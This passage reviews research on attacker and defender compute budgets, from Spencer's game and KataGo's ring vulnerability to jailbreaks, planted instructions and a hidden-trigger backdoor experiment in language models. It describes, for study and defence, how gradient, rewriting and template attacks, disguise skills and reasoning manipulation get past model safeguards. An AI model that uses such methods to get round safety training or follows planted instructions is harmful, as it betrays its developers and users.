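| **The budgets allow a robust defence** | Evidence of robustness, but only as strong as the attackers | The training fell short, and a better policy exists |
| **The budgets rule one out** | The attackers were too weak, or the model doesn't match the test | The expected result, which no retraining can change |

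The bottom left cell is the most dangerous because the test record looks perfect even though a successful attack must exist. If no defence can meet the standard under the current budget and rules, more training can still reduce the defender's average losses, but success requires a larger budget, different rules or a lower standard.

When the threshold is unknown, we can't tell which row a failure belongs in. Shah and colleagues had this problem when their defender lost to an attacker with a 10 percent surplus. Games with a known threshold are useful for testing because they avoid it.

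### Spencer's game as a laboratory

Spencer's game, in which the defender destroys one of two sets of pieces each turn, has a threshold at a potential of 1, below which the defender can always win with correct play. In 2018, Raghu and colleagues trained defenders from starting positions with a chosen potential, so they could attribute every loss from a position below 1 to the learned policy.

Even the simplest network, one without hidden layers, can represent the best policy, which is to add up a fixed weight for each piece and destroy the heavier set. In harder games, two of the three learning algorithms still struggled to find this policy with such a network and did better with a larger one. All three got worse as the number of levels rose or as the starting potential approached 1, where the defender has less room for error. Some defenders even destroyed an empty set instead of one containing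 a single piece.

The defenders' performance also depended heavily on which attacker they had trained against. Raghu and colleagues trained some defenders from a starting potential of 0.95 against the optimal attacker, which divides the potential as evenly as possible. They then tested these defenders against an attacker that puts only 10 to 40 percent of the potential in the lighter set. This attacker is weaker in theory, because a defender who destroys the heavier set removes more than half the potential, but these defenders did markedly worse against it.

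A likely reason is that the defender learns little from even splits. If a potential of 0.95 splits into two halves of 0.475, the defender can destroy either one and still be winning, because the other doubles to 0.95. If the split is 0.57 and 0.38, destroying the smaller set leaves 0.57, which doubles to 1.14, and the game is lost. A defender that has mostly seen even splits has had few chances to learn to destroy the larger set. An attack that is poor against the best defence can therefore work very well against a particular policy, so a test should include attackers that no expert would choose.

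The pieces can be divided in too many ways for a learning program to handle directly, but Raghu and colleagues proved that an optimal attacker only has to choose a level. Pieces above that level go into one set, pieces below it go into the other, and pieces on it are split to balance the two. Defenders trained against a learned attacker of this kind did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, even though they had not faced it before.

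The same experiment produced a case for the bottom left cell of the table. The attacker can force a win from a potential of 1.1 on a board with 15 levels, and an attacker trained on its own did beat the optimal defender from that position. When attacker and defender trained together, the defender won, but only because the attacker had failed to learn the winning attack.

Self-play, in which one network plays both sides, did even better than training against a programmed attacker. The network learns only to predict which of two sets has the higher potential, and every game trains this skill because both sides use it. The defender destroys the set with the higher predicted potential, while the attacker moves the dividing line back and forth until the two sets appear equal.

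Raghu and colleagues also found that counting mistakes is a poor way to compare policies. They compared a defender trained on the correct moves with one trained by reinforcement learning. The first chose the right set more often but lost more games, and the difference grew with the number of levels. It made more fatal mistakes, which turn a winning position into a losing one. With a total of 0.6 split into 0.35 and 0.25, destroying the wrong set leaves a potential of 0.7, and the defender can still win. With a total of 0.95 split into 0.6 and 0.35, the same kind of error loses the game against a competent attacker. Where a winning region is known, counting how often a policy leaves it is more informative than measuring its overall accuracy.

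The experiments used small networks and old algorithms, so the scores don't predict how a current system would do. Later work can still copy the design, which uses a known threshold, includes unfamiliar attackers and counts fatal mistakes separately.

### A drone with a limited battery

*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, August 2026) applied a similar comparison to a game without a known threshold. A drone guards four targets on a five-by-five grid, far from the base where it recharges. Every move uses one unit of energy. An attack lasts three steps, and the drone stops it by reaching the target in time. The attacker sees where the drone is but not how much energy it has left.

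Mareddy first tested a hand-written defender against a worst-case attacker and measured how many attacks the defender stopped at different battery capacities. In a separate experiment, the attacker and defender learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of its environment.

| Battery capacity | Attacks stopped by the hand-written defender | Attacks stopped with independent learning, average over training |
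|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | |
| 12 | 0% | |
| 16 | 33% | 23% |
| 20 | 25% | 30% |
| 24 | 50% | 29% |
| 28 | 71% | 25% |
| 32 | | 26% |
| 36 | 70% | |

The hand-written defender improves greatly with more energy, while independent learning stays near 25 percent at every capacity. At 28 units, the learned policies stopped about a third as many attacks as a simple rule did, so the training limited them there, not the battery.

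Mareddy calls the hand-written defender's results a ceiling on achievable security, but a cleverer defender might do better. If the attacker in the measurement was the worst case, the results are a lower bound on the guaranteed value. They also fall as the battery grows from 16 to 20 units, but the true guaranteed value can't fall, since a drone with a larger battery can ignore the extra capacity. The zeros at 8 and 12 units are plausible because a round trip between opposite corners of the grid takes 16 moves, but one defender's failure doesn't prove that every defender would fail.

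Independent learning did badly because each side kept adapting to the other's latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one learner settles on rock, the other moves to paper, the first moves to scissors, and so on. The latest policy is always easy to beat, even though the average over the cycle may be close to the ideal equal mixture. In one set of runs, the share of attacks stopped fell from 25 percent in the first half of training to 9 percent in the second.

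Mareddy therefore tried neural fictitious self-play, which trains a second network on each side to imitate the average of that side's past best responses. One run with a capacity of 20 units settled at 87 percent, more than three times the supposed ceiling. This could mean that the learned defender is much better than the hand-written one, or that the attacker it trained with was weak. The only way to find out is to train a new attacker against the frozen defender, and Mareddy had not finished that test. A second run was less stable. Mareddy also had not finished the experiments on whether attackers learn to strike while the drone recharges and whether the drone learns to hide its recharging.

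### Safe networks in very different condition

A threshold shows whether a defender can meet a standard, but not how well the defender performs while meeting it. Hsain and Almuhammadi measured both for five versions of a five-machine network. The defender must never let the database and the backup server be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and must usually keep at least three machines running. They calculated the winning region for each version and found that a safe defence exists in all five.

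The researchers then let a learning attacker and a learning defender play inside the winning region. A filter blocked every move that would leave this region, so the defender could not break the safety rules however badly it played. Over ten training runs per network, they measured the average share of machines that were clean, meaning in working order and free of the attacker.

| Network | Winning positions out of 150,000 | Machines clean |
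|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Many more links between machines | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| Attacker may destroy machines without limit | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two machines have to keep running | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| One forgotten link removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

In the network with many links, 22.7 percent of machines stayed clean, compared with 80.7 percent in the network with a link removed, even though the two differ by only 548 winning positions. The attacker can eventually reach every machine in both networks, and the links determine how fast it spreads. Its speed hardly affects whether a safe response exists but greatly affects how much repair work the defender has. The extra links also did far more harm than removing the limit on the attacker's destructive moves.

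A safe defence is proven to exist, but the shares of clean machines depend on how well both programs learned. A better attacker might lower the 80.7 percent share. The researchers would have to make a share of clean machines the standard and solve the game again to guarantee it.

The experiment also shows how a smaller budget can make an attacker look stronger. The proof about winning regions implies that limiting the attacker to two destructive moves per engagement, as the reference network does, can never hurt a defender who plays perfectly. During training, however, the limited attacker did more damage than the unlimited one until about episode 1,769 of 3,000.

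The limited attacker did better early in training because of how the attackers explore. Each starts with 15 actions, of which five spread to another machine, five destroy a machine and five do nothing. Only spreading can compromise a clean machine. The unlimited attacker spreads in a third of its random trials. Once the limited attacker has used its two destructive moves, it has ten actions left and spreads in half of its random trials, so it discovers the useful attack sooner. The unlimited attacker overtook it only after much longer training, so stopping at episode 1,000 would have wrongly suggested that a larger budget makes this attacker less dangerous.

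### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

The clearest case of a defender losing despite having far more training comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that trains by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games.

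The attacking policy wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Amateurs easily beat the same policy. Researchers call a policy like this adversarial because it works by making one opponent play badly.

Go is a finite game in which both sides see everything, so under rules that exclude draws, one colour can always force a win. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often therefore wins at least half its games, and a policy that loses 97 percent of its games has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. This weakness didn't show in KataGo's very high average strength because ordinary opponents don't play for a ring.

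Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had begun adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the original type of neural network was causing the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program. The programs also look ahead before each move, and the number of search steps is a separate budget that can grow after training.

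| Defender | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's | Defender's search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10% | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo with attack positions, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with attack positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with attack positions, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
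| KataGo with attack positions, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers used only 600 search steps per move. The vision transformer is the one defender with less training than its attacker, mainly because that attacker started from the original attacker and its total includes the original's training.

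Each repair worked against the attacks it was built for. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to any of the attackers it had trained against. It would have passed a test that reused those attackers, and only new ones revealed the remaining weakness. Most of the new attackers still used a ring, in a different shape or with different stones inside it. KataGo's developer makes the same point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the work. A human who has learned the trick can recognise all these variants, but the programs had to learn nearly every one separately. One new attack instead got KataGo to give away two stones, then relied on a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing.

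The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. One attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 search steps per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. When the same defender used 256 search steps, an attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor to win over 60 percent of games, less than the original attacker had needed against the unrepaired program.

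These results are consistent with the rule that the larger budget usually wins, because that rule compares what both sides spend within a game, under the best possible play. KataGo's training compute went into beating copies of itself, which almost never attack with a ring, while the attacker's went into beating one frozen opponent. In the nine-round repair, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Fixing a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but the defender must find every important attack in advance, because the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed.

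Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of generating varied attacks, and training methods such as PSRO that keep a population of opponents. They also suggest a defender that updates while an attacker is still probing it. Such a defender could fix a weakness before the attacker has learned to use it, but it would be vulnerable to an attacker who exploits its learning process, like the one in Arslantas and colleagues' simulation.

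## Language-model defences and the compute spent on each side

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions that outsiders plant in documents or web pages. Like the Go programs, these models often fail against attacks that their training didn't cover. The attacker searches for an input, often called a jailbreak, that gets past the training. The attacker's budget is the number of queries or the amount of computing available for the search. The developer can spend computing on training before release, or on reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer.

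### How far the analogy goes

As in an allocation game, the result of an attack on a language model depends on the resources both sides use. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's compute. After adversarial training, in which a model trains on successful attacks, an attacker needs more compute to reach the same success rate.

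Unlike an allocation game, this contest has no known guaranteed value. One probably exists formally, because models limit the length of their inputs, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10^5000 inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to search for a best response, so exploitability is unknown. The payoff can also be unclear, since people disagree about which answers are harmful.

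New kinds of attack on language models keep appearing, whereas the attacker in Colonel Blotto can only choose different numbers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which attacks designed specifically for 12 recent defences broke them more than 90 percent of the time. Failure rates in the defences' original tests had been near zero.

Attackers can also copy and reuse each other's successful prompts, whereas a unit sent to one battlefield can't be used on the others. If a search takes 1,000 queries and 500 people use the result, each success takes two queries on average. The developer's training is also reusable, because it protects every later conversation without further training. Reasoning isn't, because the developer has to spend compute on it again for every query.

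### Plotting risk against attacker compute

Most tests measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, which counts all queries equally regardless of how much computing each one takes. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measured the attacker's computing in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). They tested ten models with up to about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The main test used 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries for each.

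The risk-compute curve has one point for each query limit. Suppose every query takes 10 TFLOPs, and 40 percent of requests succeed on the first query and another 20 percent on the second. With a limit of one query, the risk is 40 percent and each request takes 10 TFLOPs. With a limit of two, the risk is 60 percent and the average rises to 16 TFLOPs, because only the 60 percent of requests that failed need a second query. The attack therefore needs an average of 16 TFLOPs per request to reach a risk of at least 50 percent, using less on easy requests and more on hard ones.

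The tests covered three attacks. A gradient attack uses the target's internal calculations to search for text to add to the request. A rewriting attack has a second language model rephrase the request after each refusal. A template attack tries ready-made disguises. Against the smallest and largest models in one family, the results were:

| Attack | TFLOPs to reach 50% risk, 0.5 billion parameters | TFLOPs, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within ten queries, small model | Success within ten queries, large model |
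|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% | 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% | 94% |

Measuring attacks by compute instead of success rate changes which one looks most dangerous. Against the larger model, rewriting succeeds slightly more often than templates within ten queries, but templates reach 50 percent risk with about 40 percent less compute. The ranking of some models also changes. Under the gradient attack, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra safety training looks safer than the 7-billion one by success rate, at 67 percent against 73. It looks weaker by compute, because the attack needs only 189 TFLOPs to reach 50 percent risk, less than half of what it needs against the 7-billion model.

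Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against expensive attacks and poorly against cheap ones. Part of this difference comes from the price of a step. One gradient step takes about 130 passes through the target model, and each pass costs more on a larger model. Working back from the reported totals, a gradient step costs about five times as much on the large model, and the attacker needs about four times as many steps. A template step costs only about a tenth more, and the attacker needs about two and a half times as many. (The paper's stated text lengths would make a single check of an answer cost about 32 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 it reports for a whole attack. The totals fit if those lengths are in characters and not tokens, which this estimate assumes.)

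Template steps use nearly the same amount of compute on both models because most of it goes to the judge, a separate model that decides whether each answer is harmful. An attacker who reads the answers wouldn't need the judge. Without it, the compute needed for the template attack would rise almost fortyfold from the small model to the large one, so the figure of 2.8 understates the relative effect of size. The conclusion still holds in absolute terms, since the template attack would still use less than a hundredth of the compute of the gradient attack on the large model.

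Even the more compute-intensive attack needs little compute by the standards of a serious adversary. The gradient runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. An attacker can also run the search on a smaller model. Text that the researchers optimised on a model with 0.5 billion parameters worked on 15 percent of requests to a different model with 8 billion, though further search on the small model brought little improvement.

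Extra safety training lowered the success rate of the rewriting attack on the 4-billion-parameter model from 98 to 75 percent but raised that of the gradient attack from 36 to 67 percent, probably because the training had used only natural-language attacks. Under the template attack, the compute needed varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so a model that resists the attack well on average can still be weak in one category.

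All these figures come from small models and at most ten queries, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. They show how to compare attacker and defender compute, but not how much compute it would take to break a leading model in late 2026.

### Reasoning as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied the attacker's and the defender's budgets in the same experiments. They gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, different amounts of reasoning without training them against the attacks. They separately varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of its text or the number of attempts (up to 25).

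In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of resources, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with hostile instructions on a web page.

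Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, then tried each prompt at the other levels:

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Success of a new attempt | Success of prompts found at other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 11.0 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6% | 30% |
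| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 (most) | 22.6 | 4% | 19% |

With only 20 successes per level, each average number of attempts is uncertain by roughly a fifth. The three middle levels are therefore indistinguishable, but the difference between the lowest and highest is probably real. The last two columns show that, at both the lowest and highest levels, a reused prompt was about four times as likely to work as a new attempt, so extra reasoning did not remove the advantage of reuse.

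More reasoning did little to stop attacks where the rules didn't clearly settle whether a request was allowed. When an automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful intent from the wording, so that a helpful answer no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the rules and the automatic grader.

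An attacker can also interfere with the defender's budget. One attack persuaded o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead, though o1-preview mostly resisted. However, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Some of those cases may have been harder, so this doesn't prove the extra reasoning caused the failures.

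The developer also spends compute on reasoning about harmless queries. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 are attacks. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each query uses a billion tokens a day, or 10 million per attack. If this only doubles the number of attempts attackers need, the exchange ratio strongly favours the attackers. The extra reasoning may still be worthwhile, because it also improves ordinary answers, and a developer can reserve the highest levels of reasoning for risky tasks.

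### When extra reasoning helps

More reasoning also did little to stop attacks on images. In October 2025, McDonald, Lei and colleagues noted in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that it reduced the success rate of one set of altered images against a version of o1 only from 46 to 39 percent. They proposed that extra compute helps only if the model can still follow its instructions on attacked inputs, which depends on how closely those inputs resemble what it was trained on.

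To test this, they compared three versions of a model that answers questions about pictures, with no, light and heavy adversarial training. The attacker adjusted pixels step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The defender's extra computing took a crude form, a protective instruction that appeared up to five times in the prompt. The average number of steps the attacker needed was:

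| Adversarial training | Size of permitted image changes | Steps, no instruction | Steps, instruction five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | Small | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| None | Large | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | Large | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | Large | 25.4 | 63.2 |

With small changes, the attack never beat the heavily trained model within the 100-step limit. With large changes, the instruction made that model about two and a half times as hard to attack, but made the untrained model only a fifth harder to attack. Training and inference-time compute therefore seem to reinforce each other, whereas a defender's resources in the allocation games simply add up.

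A second test, on 200 altered images, is less convincing. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points without adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two as benefits because the first missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. But 6.5 and 9.5 points are 13 and 19 images, and a difference of six images is too small to show that one model benefits and the other doesn't. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone did not produce the benefit.

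Extra reasoning can help an attacker who can read it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the researchers judged only the final answer, more reasoning raised one model's resistance to planted instructions from about 35 to 75 percent, but resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed. When they judged the reasoning as well, another model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as reasoning increased.

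If every token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at one in 10,000, this probability is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. How much it matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret password that appears in the reasoning is already a breach, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model reasons about it but does not follow it.

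### The cost of protecting a larger model

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) measured how the compute needed for adversarial training changes with model size. It used Howe and colleagues' data on eight spam filters built from language models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method and decision rule before examining the outcomes. Canale counted all the compute used in adversarial training, including the search for attacks to train on, until attack success fell to 10 percent or less and was still that low at the next check.

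For a model with N parameters, this cost grew in proportion to

N^0.60,

with a 95 percent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. Doubling a model's size therefore raised the cost of protecting it by about half. The original training cost doubles with size, so defence became relatively cheaper, falling from about 0.3 percent of that cost for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

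The exponent applies to an attacker who takes exactly 128 search steps per example at every model size. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the attack used several hundred times as much compute on the largest filter as on the smallest. The exponent doesn't predict what happens if attackers take more steps as models become more valuable. It also applies only to familiar attacks, because training and testing used the same kind.

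The same experiments gave Howe and colleagues a less comforting result: at each model size they studied, attack success rises if both sides double their compute. If a defender has to quadruple its compute to make the attacker double its own, the defender's budget grows with the square of the attacker's, whereas it grew with the square root under the pricing scheme for server requests. This result is compatible with Canale's, because Canale compares the compute used for defence with the compute used to build the model, while Howe and colleagues compare it with the compute used for attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

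The exponent is also uncertain because the smallest filters went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, which may have inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest filters, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although one was too uncertain to classify. When the filters trained against a weaker, random attack instead, none reached the 10 percent target against the stronger attack, so there were no compute figures to fit.

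A second experiment by Canale shows that a defence's success can depend on knowing the attack. Canale planted a hidden trigger in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made the models give a fixed hostile reply. A defender who knew the trigger removed this behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five models.

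### A game of combined disguises

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a game model that predicts diminishing returns to the defender's budget. The attacker hides a harmful aim behind a disguise made of one or more "skills", such as metaphor or role-play. The defender divides a budget of c units among all pairs of an aim and a disguise. One unit is enough to detect a pair every time, and half a unit detects it half the time. The attacker knows these detection rates and always picks the disguise least likely to be detected for its aim.

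In the basic version, work on one disguise doesn't help against any other. If there are n disguises, c is at most n, and the most common aim accounts for a share p of all attacks, the attacker's success rate under the best defence is

1 − (c/n) × p.

With ten disguises, five units and p = 1/2, the attacker succeeds 75 percent of the time. The defender spends all five units on the most common aim and spreads them evenly over the disguises, because the attacker would choose any disguise that was covered less. The coverage formula for patrols applies here, with disguises as the targets.

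The formula is linear in c, so returns are constant in this range. They fall once the defender has fully covered the most common aim and moves on to the next. If three aims account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of attacks, each of the first ten units cuts the attacker's success by 5 percentage points, each of the next ten by 3 and each of the last ten by 2.

The claim of diminishing returns comes from an extended version, in which work on one disguise partly protects against others. A defender whose budget is halfway between two others' can average their best allocations and get at least the average of their coverage. An extra unit of budget is therefore never worth more than the one before, but the proof doesn't show that returns strictly diminish. Each unit is worth the same when all aims are equally common and protection doesn't carry over between disguises. The proof also treats the attacker's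 choices as fixed, though the same averaging argument works for an attacker who always picks the weakest disguise.

The result depends on detection rising in proportion to effort until it reaches 100 percent. Real defences may need a minimum amount of effort before they work at all, so the first units may achieve almost nothing and later ones a great deal. McDonald and colleagues' results suggest this, since extra compute did little for a model without adversarial training.

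How far protection carries over from one pair of skills to another matters even more. Ten skills make 45 pairs. With no carry-over, a defender who spreads five units evenly over the pairs detects a single aim 11 percent of the time. If a unit spent on one pair is also a tenth as effective against every other pair, detection rises to 60 percent. The evidence on carry-over is mixed. Howe and colleagues found that larger models often generalise better to a new kind of attack, but the Go programs had to learn nearly every variant separately.

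The model includes a budget for the defender but not for the attacker. It assumes the attacker finds the weakest disguise without searching, although in the paper's own experiments the attacker first tests each disguise with five prompts. Testing ten single skills takes 50 prompts per aim, and testing every pair would take 225. More combinations therefore mean more work for both sides, and the formula is best read as a worst case for the defender.

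The main experiments varied the attacker's options but not the defender's budget. Against GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that got past the filters with a useful answer rose from 20 percent with two skills to 45 percent with ten, and to 50 percent when skills were used in pairs. This supports the prediction that more disguises help the attacker, but it doesn't test the claim about diminishing returns.

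### What a robustness claim should report

One measure of a defence is the amount of resources an attacker uses per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average amount used per request by the share of requests that succeed, then compares the result with the same figure for an undefended model. If an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per request and succeeds on 10 percent of requests, it uses 200 queries per success. If it needs only 2.5 queries per success against the undefended model, the defence has multiplied the number of queries needed by 80.

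The average number of queries per success can mislead if the test doesn't state the attacker's budget. Suppose half of all requests succeed on the first query and the rest never do. With a limit of ten queries per request, each success takes 11 queries on average, and with a limit of 100 it takes 101. A sensible attacker would give up on each request after one query and need only two per success. The defence is the same in all three cases, so a report should include the whole curve of risk against the attacker's budget.

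It should also describe both budgets in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Spent in advance | Computing and staff time to develop the attack, including work on other models | Training compute, including the search for attacks to train on |
| Spent during use | Queries and compute per request, and whether the limit is hard or average | Reasoning and filtering per query, including harmless queries |
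| Knowledge | Access to the model's internals, its reasoning and the design of the defence | Which attacks the training included |
| Reuse | Whether attackers start with prompts that worked before | Whether the defender can update during the test |

A report should also state who or what judged the answers, the results for each category of harm, and how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass any test of this kind.

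A useful claim might be, "The model gave a harmful answer to at most 4 percent of requests in any category after 5,000 processor-hours of adversarial training, using an average of 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per query. Attackers knew the design of the defence, started with a library of earlier successes, and could use up to 1,000 queries and ten processor-hours on each request."
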